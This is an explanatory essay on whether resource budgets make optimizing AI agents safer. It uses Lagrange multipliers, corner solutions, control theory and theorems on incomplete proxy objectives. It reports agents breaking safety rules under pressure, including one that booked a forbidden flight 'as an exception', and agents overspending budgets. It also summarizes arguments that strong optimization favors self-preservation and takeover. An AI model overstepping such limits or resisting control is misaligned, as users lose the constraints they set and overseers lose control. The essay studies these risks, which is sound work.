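# Do Resource Budgets Make Optimizing Agents Safer or Push Them to Extremes?

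## What a budget, a binding constraint and a shadow price are

A resource budget is a cap on how much of something, such as money, time, computing power or accident risk, an agent may use in pursuit of a goal. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) place such caps on software that acts with little supervision, partly to save money and partly for safety. Constrained optimization, the mathematics of finding the best permitted option, describes how a cap affects an agent that maximizes.

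One of two rival expectations about resource budgets is that a capped agent can do less harm. Many fears about advanced AI assume that a system with an open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself, whatever the goal is. Eric Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, replies that bounded tasks give no such reason, since finishing an assignment on time and on budget "isn't an open-ended objective". Official guidance from Singapore's IMDA, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also recommends limits on an agent's tools, its autonomy and the area it can affect. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists caps on tool calls, cost and exposure as "risk budgeting", and adds that such methods usually give up some autonomy and performance for predictability.

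The other expectation is that a capped agent will sacrifice other things to get the most out of its capped resource. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which safety rules conflicted with the goal. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed 71 percent of the rules that applied to it under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 61 to 69 percent. The pressure combined scarce resources with urgent wording, so scarcity alone may not explain the drop in rule-following.

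IMDA notes that AI agents have no agreed definition, but that they usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent more simply, as a policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A policy is a rule that determines which action, or which probabilities over actions, an agent takes in each state. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward.

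The objective is the quantity that the agent maximizes, whether by design or through training. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated warehouse in which the objective is the cash accumulated over 24 weeks. A real owner would also care about the staff and next year's suppliers, so cash is only a proxy, an objective that approximates what the designer wants. The agent also faces limits on spending, time and storage space. The plans that respect every limit form the feasible set.

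### Maximizing under a limit

The standard problem is to maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b. Here x is an option, f(x) is the value of the objective under that option, g(x) is the amount of the resource it uses, and b is the budget. The usual tool for solving it is the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = f(x) − λ(g(x) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a term in the objective. Each unit of use above b subtracts λ, each unit left over adds λ, and x may then range freely. The number λ is called the multiplier, and the task is to find the λ at which the unconstrained maximum equals the constrained one. Many textbooks, including Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, minimize instead, which flips the signs.

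Such a multiplier does not always exist, but it does for convex problems with at least one option strictly inside the limit. Roughly, a problem is convex when a blend of any two permitted options is also permitted and scores at least as well as the average of the two.

Where the right multiplier exists, a short argument fixes its relation to the budget. Let x* be the best permitted option. Since g(x*) ≤ b, the charge λ(g(x*) − b) is zero or negative, so L(x*, λ) is at least f(x*). The free maximum of L is at least as large again. At the right multiplier the free maximum equals f(x*), which leaves no room for a gap anywhere in the chain, and so

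λ(g(x*) − b) = 0.

This condition is called complementary slackness. If the best option leaves some of the budget unspent, the limit is slack and λ is zero. If λ is positive, the constraint is binding, which means the best option uses the whole budget and loosening the limit would improve the objective.

Using up a budget does not guarantee a positive multiplier. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a design for governing AI agents that applies these conditions to a cap on computation, treats λ as positive whenever the agent uses exactly the full cap. It usually is, but an agent whose ideal plan happens to cost exactly fifty dollars will spend all of a fifty-dollar budget and have no use for another dollar, so λ is zero.

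### The shadow price

If V(b) is the best achievable value of the objective when the budget is b, then under suitable smoothness conditions the multiplier λ is the derivative of V, the rate at which the best value rises as the budget grows. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove this by differentiating the Lagrangian at the optimum. Changing b also changes the best x, but because x was already optimal, that shift has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian, leaving only λ. Economists call λ the shadow price because a firm short of a raw material should pay up to λ for one more unit of it.

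Suppose an agent can divide ten hours between two activities, spending x hours on the first and y on the second. Each hour of the first earns 3 and each hour of the second earns 2. The problem is to maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 10, with x and y at least zero. The best plan is x = 10 and y = 0, for a total of 30. With eleven hours the total would be 33, so the shadow price of an hour is 3.

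The Lagrangian, which simplifies to (3 − λ)x + (2 − λ)y + 10λ, gives the same answer. If λ is below 3, every extra unit of x adds to the total, so there is no finite maximum. If λ is above 3, every unit of either activity reduces the total, so the agent does neither. The budget then goes unused while its shadow price is positive, which complementary slackness rules out. So λ must be 3. The second activity gets no hours, even though it is worth two-thirds as much as the first, because in a problem this simple every hour has the same best use.

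If we add another limit, x ≤ 12, the best plan still has x = 10. The new limit is slack, and its shadow price is zero because raising it to 13 would change nothing. But if the agent had fourteen hours, the limit would bind. The agent would put 12 into the first activity and 2 into the second, for a total of 40. Another hour would then be worth only 2, and raising the limit on x by one would be worth 1, because the agent could move an hour from the second activity to the first.

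A shadow price is therefore reliable only near the current budget. At the price of 3, four extra hours should have raised the total from 30 to 42, but the total reached only 40. Omar Antolín Camarena's *Dual variables as marginal values* proves that in linear problems, a forecast from the current price never falls below the true new optimum and is typically exact for small enough changes. A Brown University course handout, *Lecture 10* (2022), defines the shadow price as the gain from raising b by one unit, but adds that the unit should be tiny compared with the total, as in a step from 5,000 to 5,001.

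Several limits can bind at once, each with its own shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts, caps the number of links it retrieves, the number of steps it takes and the amount of text it processes. Each cap's multiplier gives the accuracy that one more unit of that resource would add. A single budget can also cover many tasks. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) divides a fixed amount of computation among a batch of questions. In the best allocation, the last unit given to each question that receives any computation brings the same gain, which equals the shadow price. Questions that would gain less than this per unit receive none.

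These results describe the best policy, and a real agent may follow a worse one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its cap was 30 or 100, with almost the same accuracy. The cap was slack, and raising it was worth almost nothing. But the same model did better once it could track its remaining budget, so more could be gained from searching than its usual policy achieved. A limit can therefore be slack because the agent uses its budget badly, as well as because the budget is large enough.

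### Three kinds of budget

A budget can limit what an agent uses in the world, such as money, inventory, fuel or calendar time, or it can limit the agent's own computation while it runs. Lin and colleagues call the first kind external and the second internal. A language model's internal budget is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes. Some resources have features of both kinds. A paid web search, for example, costs money and is also part of how the agent works out its answer.

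Neither of these restricts optimization pressure, which is how far a selection or training process moves behavior toward whatever scores highest. Developers can cap it by stopping training early or by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this limit matters most, because training never instills an objective perfectly and strong optimization of a general-purpose agent favors behavior such as self-preservation and resistance to control. It concludes that the risk is contained only if optimization is limited. The argument is theoretical and would need evidence about how much optimization is too much.

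We can infer little from the success of one kind of budget about whether the others will work, because each limits a different resource. A trading agent with a hundred dollars to spend may still have had months of training and may still reason for an hour before each trade. Capping its tokens would not restrict its access to the bank account.

### Prices, limits and impossible limits

A designer who wants an agent to use less of something can set a limit, which forbids use beyond a total, or a price, which subtracts a fixed amount from the objective for every unit used. In convex problems, a price equal to the limit's multiplier supports the same solution as the limit. *UtilityBench* (2026), which scores language models when some errors are worse than others, relies on this relationship to prove that a cap on needless refusals to answer is equivalent to a constant penalty per refusal, with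 the penalty as the shadow price.

Even then, the price controls the amount used less tightly than the limit does. In the ten-hour example, an agent that pays 3 per hour and has no cap is indifferent between working zero hours, ten or a thousand. It would work without end at a price of 2.99 and not at all at 3.01. If the first activity began to earn 4 an hour, a cap of ten hours would still hold the agent to ten and the shadow price would rise to 4, but a price fixed at 3 would no longer restrain it.

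In a non-convex problem, there may be no price that leads to the same solution as the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example: minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε smaller than 1. The solution uses the whole allowance, so sin(x) = ε. If a penalty of c per unit of sin(x) replaces the limit, any c below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 leads to x = 0, which uses none of the allowance. They also describe removing half the connections from a neural network, where finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs. They recommend stating non-negotiable requirements as limits, because a penalty lets training trade them away. For example, a model that must never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few if doing so makes it more helpful. They accept penalties for softer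 preferences.

However, a limit doesn't penalize use below the cap, so the agent has no reason to stop short of it if using more brings any gain. This partly explains the disagreement over capped agents. Drexler assumes a fixed task, where optimizing means finishing with as few resources as possible, so every unit used counts against the agent. But an agent told to achieve as much as it can with a fixed budget will normally use all of it.

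All this assumes that the limit holds. Many limits on language-model agents are only written in their instructions, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) finds that agents often overspend a stated budget unless overspending had consequences in training. IMDA therefore prefers controls that block a forbidden action over prompts that ask the agent not to take it.

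A tight limit also differs from an impossible one. If the ten-hour agent must give at least four hours to the second activity, its best plan is six hours on the first and four on the second. The total is 26, which is worse than before but acceptable. If it must also give at least eight hours to the first, the requirements add up to twelve hours and the feasible set is empty, so there is no best permitted option and no shadow price. Unless the agent declines the task, it has to break a constraint, and it will tend to break the one that is most weakly enforced.

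Jiang and Tang describe such a case. An agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using air travel, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. When the wording stressed that the trip was urgent, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". Without that wording, it correctly reported that no permitted route existed. Their averages combine impossible tasks like this one with tasks that only made a violation tempting, so we cannot tell from them how agents behave under tight but workable limits.

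Agents are also slow to report that a task has become impossible. Lin and colleagues asked five language models at each step of recorded runs whether they could still finish within budget. On failed runs, the models still answered yes more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

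## When a limit produces a corner solution and when a compromise

The ten-hour agent spent every hour on its better-paid activity and none on the other, but the limit alone did not cause this. If the objective had diminishing returns, the same agent could divide its time under the same limit. In both cases it would use all ten hours, so the constraint would bind and the shadow price would be positive. Whether the agent specializes or compromises depends on whether the objective and the limits are straight or curved.

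A corner solution is an optimum at an extreme point of the feasible set, where some variables take their lowest or highest allowed value. A compromise solution divides the resource among several uses and sets none of them to its lowest or highest allowed value.

### Why linear problems have extreme solutions

An objective is linear if each unit of an activity adds the same amount, as in 3x + 2y. If the limits are also linear and they bound every variable, the feasible set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners called vertices. For x + y ≤ 10, with x and y at least zero, it is a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

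A linear objective on a polytope always has an optimum at a vertex. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. In the triangle, the vertices score 0, 30 and 20. The plan (6, 4) is 60 percent of (10, 0) plus 40 percent of (0, 10), so it scores 26. The same reasoning applies to policies, which form a polytope if we describe each one by how often it takes each action in each state.

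If both activities scored 3 an hour, every way of dividing the ten hours would score 30. But even a tiny difference between the rates makes it best to spend all ten hours on one activity. If the second activity scores 2.99 an hour, the best plan is (10, 0), and if it scores 3.01, the best plan is (0, 10). An agent that slightly misjudges the rates can therefore choose the opposite extreme from the best plan.

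The number of resource limits also caps how many activities receive anything at a vertex. With n activities, a vertex is a point where at least n independent constraints hold exactly. If only m of the constraints are resource limits, at least n − m of those that hold exactly must be conditions that stop an activity from going below zero. So at least n − m activities get nothing, and at most m get something. An agent with a hundred possible projects and a single linear budget has an optimal plan that funds just one. With separate limits on money, time and storage, it has an optimal plan that funds at most three.

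A cap on a single activity counts as one of the m limits. That is why the fourteen-hour agent, which could spend at most 12 hours on the first activity, spent the other 2 on the second. A designer can spread an agent's effort by adding caps like this, but a linear agent will usually reach each cap before it moves to the next activity.

Increasing returns favor corners even more strongly. Under 3x² + 2y², the plan (10, 0) scores 300 and (0, 10) scores 200, while the mixed plan (6, 4) scores 140.

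### How curvature produces a compromise

Suppose instead that the objective is 3 ln x + 2 ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra hour is now worth about 3/x in the first activity and 2/y in the second, so each hour adds less than the one before. At the best plan both values equal the shadow price λ, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving some time from one activity to the other. That gives x = 3/λ and y = 2/λ. Because x and y must add up to ten, λ is 0.5 and the best plan is (6, 4).

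This plan shifts gradually as the weights change. Raising the weight on the second activity from 2 to 3 moves the split to (5, 5). The linear agent would have no reason to leave (10, 0) until the weights were equal.

The linear agent also chose (6, 4) once it had to reserve four hours for the second activity, so the schedules alone could not show which agent was which. Given an eleventh hour, the linear agent would put all of it into the first activity, for (7, 4), and the logarithmic agent would move to (6.6, 4.4).

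A curved limit, such as a cap on KL divergence, can have the same effect as a curved objective. If the agent maximizes 3x + 2y subject to x² + y² ≤ 100, the best plan is about (8.3, 5.5), because as x approaches 10, each further increase requires giving up more y.

### Do diminishing returns rule out corners?

One could reasonably object that corner solutions are an artifact of linear examples, and that a realistic objective should lead to a compromise because most things people want have diminishing returns.

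The logarithm is a special case, however. The marginal value of time, 3/x or 2/y, grows without bound as the time spent approaches zero, so every activity is worth starting. Economists include this property in the Inada conditions. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) lists them: more of a good is always better, each extra unit adds less, the gain from another unit shrinks to zero as the quantity grows, and that gain becomes infinite as the quantity approaches zero. Diminishing returns are only the second condition and don't guarantee that every activity gets some time. The last condition is needed for that.

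The function 3 ln(x + 20) + 2 ln(y + 20), where x and y are the hours spent on two activities, has diminishing returns everywhere. The first activity's marginal value starts at 0.15 per hour and falls to 3/30, or 0.10, after ten hours. The second activity's marginal value starts at 2/20, which is also 0.10. With ten hours or fewer, the best plan therefore gives all the time to the first activity. With thirty hours, it gives 22 to the first and 8 to the second.

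A corner solution appears whenever the last unit of the budget is worth more in the best use than the first unit would be in any alternative. Over a short enough range, a smooth returns curve is nearly straight, so a small budget can produce a corner that a larger one would remove. The objection therefore holds only where returns diminish substantially within the agent's budget. Tightening the budget may make the agent's plan more lopsided, although it also reduces how much the agent can spend on it.

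### One movement under three budgets

The same kinds of solution appear in control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time. Suppose an object of mass 1 is at rest and must come to rest again a distance of 1 away. A motor can apply any force u between −1 and 1. The best way to use the motor depends on whether we want to minimize time, fuel or squared effort. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Constrained Optimal Control* (2008) work through this problem for general starting points.

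The usual tool is Pontryagin's minimum principle, which turns the choice of a whole schedule of forces into a separate choice at each moment. It assigns the object's velocity a time-varying multiplier p(t), similar to a shadow price. At each moment, the best force u minimizes the running cost plus p(t)u. For this object, p(t) is linear in time.

When the goal is to minimize time, the running cost is 1 per unit of time whatever the motor does, so only p(t)u depends on the force. That term is linear in u, and the allowed forces form a line segment with vertices at −1 and 1. The best force is therefore always at one end or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. The motor switches only when p(t) changes sign, and because p(t) is a straight line, that happens at most once. The motor pushes at full force for one unit of time, which covers half the distance, and then brakes at full force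 for another, so the trip takes T = 2.

When the goal is to minimize fuel, the running cost is |u|, and we need a deadline because a slower trip always uses less. Let T = 4. The cost is linear on each side of zero with a kink at zero, so the candidates for u are −1, 0 and 1. The motor burns at full force for a time s, coasts at speed s, and brakes for another s. The distance covered is sT − s², which equals 1 when s = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) proves that, under a technical condition, the least-fuel schedule also keeps the motor on for the shortest total time. In this example, the motor is off for 87 percent of the trip. Extreme behavior can thus mean doing nothing most of the time, which is often harmless.

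With the same deadline, we can instead minimize squared effort, the total of u² over the trip. Halving this total does not change the best plan, and the best force at each moment then minimizes u²/2 + p(t)u. This sum is curved in u and lowest at u = −p(t). The force therefore falls linearly from 6/T² at the start to −6/T² at the end. For T = 4 it peaks at 0.375, well inside the limit.

| Quantity minimized | Trip time | Best force | Peak force | Fuel used | Squared effort |
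|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | Full thrust, then full braking | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fuel | 4 | Two short full burns around a coast | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Squared effort | 4 | Steady decline from thrust to braking | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

A tight enough deadline pushes the smooth plan to the motor's limit. Its peak force, 6/T², rises as the deadline tightens and reaches the limit at T = √6, or about 2.45. Stanford ASL's course slides, *Pontryagin's Minimum Principle (PMP); computational methods*, call this kind of control "saturating", because the force follows the smooth formula until it hits a bound and then stays there. At T = 2.1 the force is at a bound for 47 percent of the trip. The shortest feasible deadline is T = 2, which only one schedule can meet. That schedule is therefore optimal under all three objectives, and it keeps the force at a bound throughout.

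Extreme behavior can therefore come from a linear objective, even under a generous budget, or from a budget so tight that it leaves no moderate option. Designers can fix the second problem by loosening the budget slightly. At T = 2 the trip uses 2 units of fuel, while at T = 2.1 the least-fuel plan uses 1.46, so 5 percent more time cuts fuel use by 27 percent.

### Extreme actions in learned controllers

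Programs that learn by trial and error also tend to push their motors to the limit. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, using eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies. Two tasks involved swinging up a pole on a cart. In the others, the program controlled a finger, a cheetah, a dog, a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The researchers used four training algorithms to compare an ordinary policy, which drew the force at each joint from a bell curve, with one that could choose only full force in either direction.

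The restricted policies generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones, which were free to choose moderate forces but also used mostly extreme ones on the finger, the walker and the four-legged robot. In theory, this could be because six of the eight tasks rewarded only the state of the body and did not penalize force. If force also enters the equations of motion linearly, choosing the force at each moment is a linear problem, as it is for the mass that must arrive as soon as possible.

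Programs might instead have favored extreme actions because they help with exploration during training. To separate the two explanations, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate a fully trained ordinary policy. Imitators limited to full force did about as well as unrestricted ones on every task except the humanoid. This suggests that the trained policy's behavior was close to bang-bang, at least in simulation.

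Penalizing force changed the results. On a cart task that penalized force, the restricted policy could balance the pole but kept incurring the penalty because it could not make small corrections. The ordinary policy used near-full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there. Adding a penalty on squared force to the walking and running tasks made movements gentler but improved robustness only slightly, and the four-legged robot scored worse on its original task.

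The penalty for using force could also lead to the opposite extreme. When rewards were rare, ordinary policies subject to the penalty learned to do almost nothing and scored about zero. The restricted policies could not avoid the penalty, so they kept moving, found the rewards and solved the tasks.

The later paper *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) started each joint with two force levels and added finer ones during training, up to nine. With a penalty on squared force, control became noticeably smoother and the original score fell only a little. Part of the earlier loss may therefore have come from poor exploration rather than a need for extreme force.

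Extreme-only policies remain competitive on some tasks. In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) compared an extreme-only policy with a method that can use up to nine force levels. The extreme-only policy scored higher on both tasks with the two-legged walker, including 738 to 713 on running. The finer method scored clearly higher on four other tasks, including 788 to 648 with the cheetah. The methods also learn differently, so the gaps can't be attributed to finer actions alone.

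A policy may often sit at a bound because of how it was trained, even if the best solution is elsewhere. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles was trained to walk, 89 percent of muscle commands were within 5 percent of a limit. Much of this came from the training method. Developers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for random behavior that encourages exploration. Many programs measure the randomness before they squeeze the command into its allowed range, so a policy earns more reward by spreading its commands far beyond the limits.

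In a version with a smoother squeeze, 71 percent of commands were near a limit. Without the bonus, the share fell to 30 percent and the walking score rose. When the researchers measured randomness after the squeeze, the share fell to 19 percent. The choice of learning method can matter even more. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods trained a humanoid to cross the same maze, and the share of action components near a limit was 0.7 percent with one method and 92.3 percent with the other.

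Pushing a policy to its bounds does not make it optimal, even when the optimal policy operates at those bounds. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) trained a standard algorithm on the least-time mass problem with random starting points. The learned policy needed 31.6 steps on average, compared with 30.3 for a near-perfect bang-bang controller, although it used at least 90 percent of full force in only 32 percent of steps. Shamass then added a training term that pushed the force toward its limits. The resulting policy used near-full force 99 percent of the time but reached the target in only 2 percent of trials, because it no longer switched from thrust to braking at the right moment.

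Rapid switching between extremes can also produce moderate behavior. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) points out that a controller limited to full force can often imitate a gentle push this way. Switching cannot help when a single extreme action is irreversible. In the paper's counterexample, a vehicle is on a knife-edge ridge, and one full-force step to either side sends it over the cliff.

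### Which learned rewards are close to linear?

A robot is at risk of a corner solution when its reward ignores effort and its motion responds linearly to force. An agent that handles money often has a linear objective. In Lin and colleagues' simulated warehouse, the last dollar of the final cash balance counts as much as the first, so any diminishing returns must come from the market, for example from customers who will buy only a limited number of units.

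Language models often learn from a sum as well. Developers train separate reward models, programs that score a response for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and add the scores with fixed weights. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this sum hides dangerous cases, because a very helpful but seriously harmful response can receive the same total as one that is acceptable on both counts. The sum also keeps rewarding extra helpfulness long after a response is helpful enough.

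A linear sum need not produce a corner solution here, because a model cannot choose its scores as freely as an agent divides its hours. If each further gain in helpfulness reduces harmlessness by a larger amount, the boundary of achievable scores is curved, and the best total may be a compromise. The usual penalty on KL divergence adds more curvature. How close the whole problem is to linear therefore depends on which combinations of scores the model can reach, which we cannot determine from the weights in the sum alone.

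Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a curved alternative on Gemma 2B, a small language model. They left the helpfulness score alone and transformed the harmlessness score r. Above a threshold of zero, r became ln(r + 1), so further gains counted for less and less. Below it, r became 2r, which doubled the penalty for harmful responses. A larger language model compared the new model's responses with those of a model trained the ordinary way. Excluding ties, it chose the new model's responses 75 percent of the time for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness.

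Diminishing returns seem to have contributed little to that improvement. The results barely changed when the researchers removed the curve and kept the doubled penalty. When they instead removed only the doubled penalty, the model became much less helpful because it often avoided answering. The transformation also does not meet the last Inada condition, because each point of harmlessness below the threshold is worth exactly 2, however low the score already is. A large enough gain in helpfulness can therefore still outweigh any given amount of harm.

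## What happens to the things the objective leaves out

So far, each agent has divided its resource among uses that its objective includes. Most real objectives omit something that people value, and the omitted things often draw on the same resource. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them.

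*Edge instantiation* illustrates Russell's point with a machine that maximizes the number of smiles in the world and therefore makes each one as small as possible. Size does not count toward the objective, but large smiles use material that could make more smiles. If the objective also ignored color, and every color required the same resources, nothing in the objective would push the machine toward an extreme color. Limited resources matter so much because an omitted variable goes to an extreme when moving it there frees resources that can increase the objective.

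### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) turn this idea into a theorem. They describe the state of the world, s, as a list of L attributes that a person values. The person's true utility U(s) and a cost function C(s) both rise with each attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute k also has a lower bound b_k.

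The agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. It then changes the world gradually while staying within the feasible set. Under the model's assumption of complete optimization, the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If one of them ended above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy includes. The final state would therefore not be the best one for the proxy, which contradicts complete optimization.

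Diminishing returns do not prevent this. The logarithmic agent gave time to both activities because the first minutes of each were extremely valuable to it. An omitted attribute adds nothing to the proxy at any level, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on even the first unit. An agent can therefore balance the attributes in its proxy while driving all the others to their minimum.

### A recommender with four attributes

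Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero.

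The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. But well-being is hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality. The agent then chooses about 7.07 of each and none of the other two attributes, so the true total is 14.1.

Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on where the system starts. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being and a total of 16. If the agent shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the total climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5) and then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so the designers could not detect the turning point by watching it. If the system had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 4, optimizing the same proxy would have left everyone better off.

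If a smaller budget limits the sum of the squares to 25, the best state has 2.5 of each attribute, and the agent with the proxy chooses about 3.54, 3.54, 0 and 0.

| Limit on the sum of squares | Best possible total | Total under the proxy | Loss | Each omitted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 25 | 10 | 7.07 | 2.9 | 0 |

The smaller budget halves the loss, but the omitted attributes still end at zero, and optimizing the proxy still forfeits 29 percent of the achievable value.

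Setting minimum levels works much better here. If the original system had to keep diversity and well-being at 4 or more, the agent would choose about 5.83, 5.83, 4 and 4, for a total of 19.7, which recovers 94 percent of the loss. But designers can set minimums only for attributes they have thought of and can measure.

### How large the loss can become

An agent can do far more damage when an omitted attribute has no lower limit near its ordinary level. Theorem 2's condition for this is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.

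This condition holds if and only if optimizing a proxy that omits an attribute can lower true utility without limit. More exactly, for any proxy that omits at least one attribute, any omitted attribute k and any utility level u, however low, complete optimization will bring true utility down to u or below if b_k is low enough. The proof that compactness implies this resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among those with true utility of at least u. From that state, the agent can lower k further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. The proxy's maximum must therefore be at a state with true utility below u.

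In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example that meets the condition. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below zero, an agent that maximizes only happiness ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would lower it that far to gain only 0.07 more happiness, and total utility would be −5.68.

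If the budget were halved to 10, beauty would still fall to −10, and the total would be −6.68. In this example, the severity of the loss depends mostly on how far the omitted attribute can fall, which the budget does not control.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their recommender as another case of Theorem 2, but its squared cost function violates the theorem's assumptions once attributes can be negative. A value of −5 uses as much of the resource as a value of 5, so the agent would stop lowering an attribute at zero even without a floor, and the total would stay at 14.1.

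They also prove that, under some technical conditions, compactness follows from diminishing returns, meaning that the true utility from spending another unit of resource on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. Diminishing returns lead an agent with a complete objective toward a compromise between attributes, but they make neglect more harmful when the objective is incomplete, because the agent keeps adding to attributes that people already have in abundance and takes from those they lack.

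Leaving something out of the objective does no harm if the best plan would neglect it anyway. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of resource adds twice as much utility when it goes to y, so an agent that knew the true utility would also reduce x to its minimum. Similarly, the ten-hour agent would have chosen the same schedule if its objective had omitted the second activity.

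### Counting everything at the wrong rates

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that listing everything people value in the objective is not enough to avoid the problem. They study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. It values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. If the agent puts too much weight on the number of meals, its best plan may be to serve as many as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

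The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The general result is that, when the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to an outcome worth η or less if and only if the frontier contains a state worth η or less. A tradeoff proxy always leads the agent to the frontier, so the agent wastes nothing, but it can lead to the worst point there.

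In the recommender, the worst points on the frontier have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, for a total of 10. If the four attributes are a, b, c and d, the proxy a + 0.001(b³ + c³ + d³) rises with all of them, yet its maximum is at (10, 0, 0, 0). Less contrived errors can also lower the total substantially. A weighted sum that counts the first attribute ten times as much as each of the others leads to about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), for a total of 12.8. The proxy that ignored two attributes led to a higher total, 14.1.

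How bad a tradeoff proxy can be depends on the shape of the feasible set. An agent can reach the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that some feasible sets allow this, but they consider such shapes unnatural, along with shapes that rule out even partial failures.

### Do these results describe real agents?

Neth points out that leaving out attributes is only one way designers simplify their goals. They may also use equal weights because they do not know the right ones, or measure something that is only correlated with what they want, such as step counts for health. Still, Neth thinks omission is worth studying because some things are so hard to measure. For example, an academic department that rewards the number of papers may get many variations on the same paper. Theorem 1 also covers proxies that are only correlated with the goal, because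 its proof assumes that the proxy rises with the attributes it includes but assumes nothing about true utility.

The theorem does not cover an objective with an ordinary target, such as making exactly 15 widgets. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that such a target can still cause trouble. Suppose the agent maximizes the expected value of −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. This expected value equals minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. An agent that already averages 15 can therefore still score higher by making its output more predictable, perhaps by building spare factories or controlling its suppliers.

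The post concludes that this could lead an agent to take over the world, but the incentive is limited. Variance can't fall below zero, so if it is currently 1, the agent can gain at most 1 by eliminating it. A modest penalty on resource use could outweigh that gain. By contrast, an agent that maximizes widgets can always gain by making more.

Neth's main criticism is that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, an agent that starts at (2, 2) raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible level. If we passed x + y through a curve that flattens out at both ends, the agent would end at the same corner, but the theorem would no longer apply.

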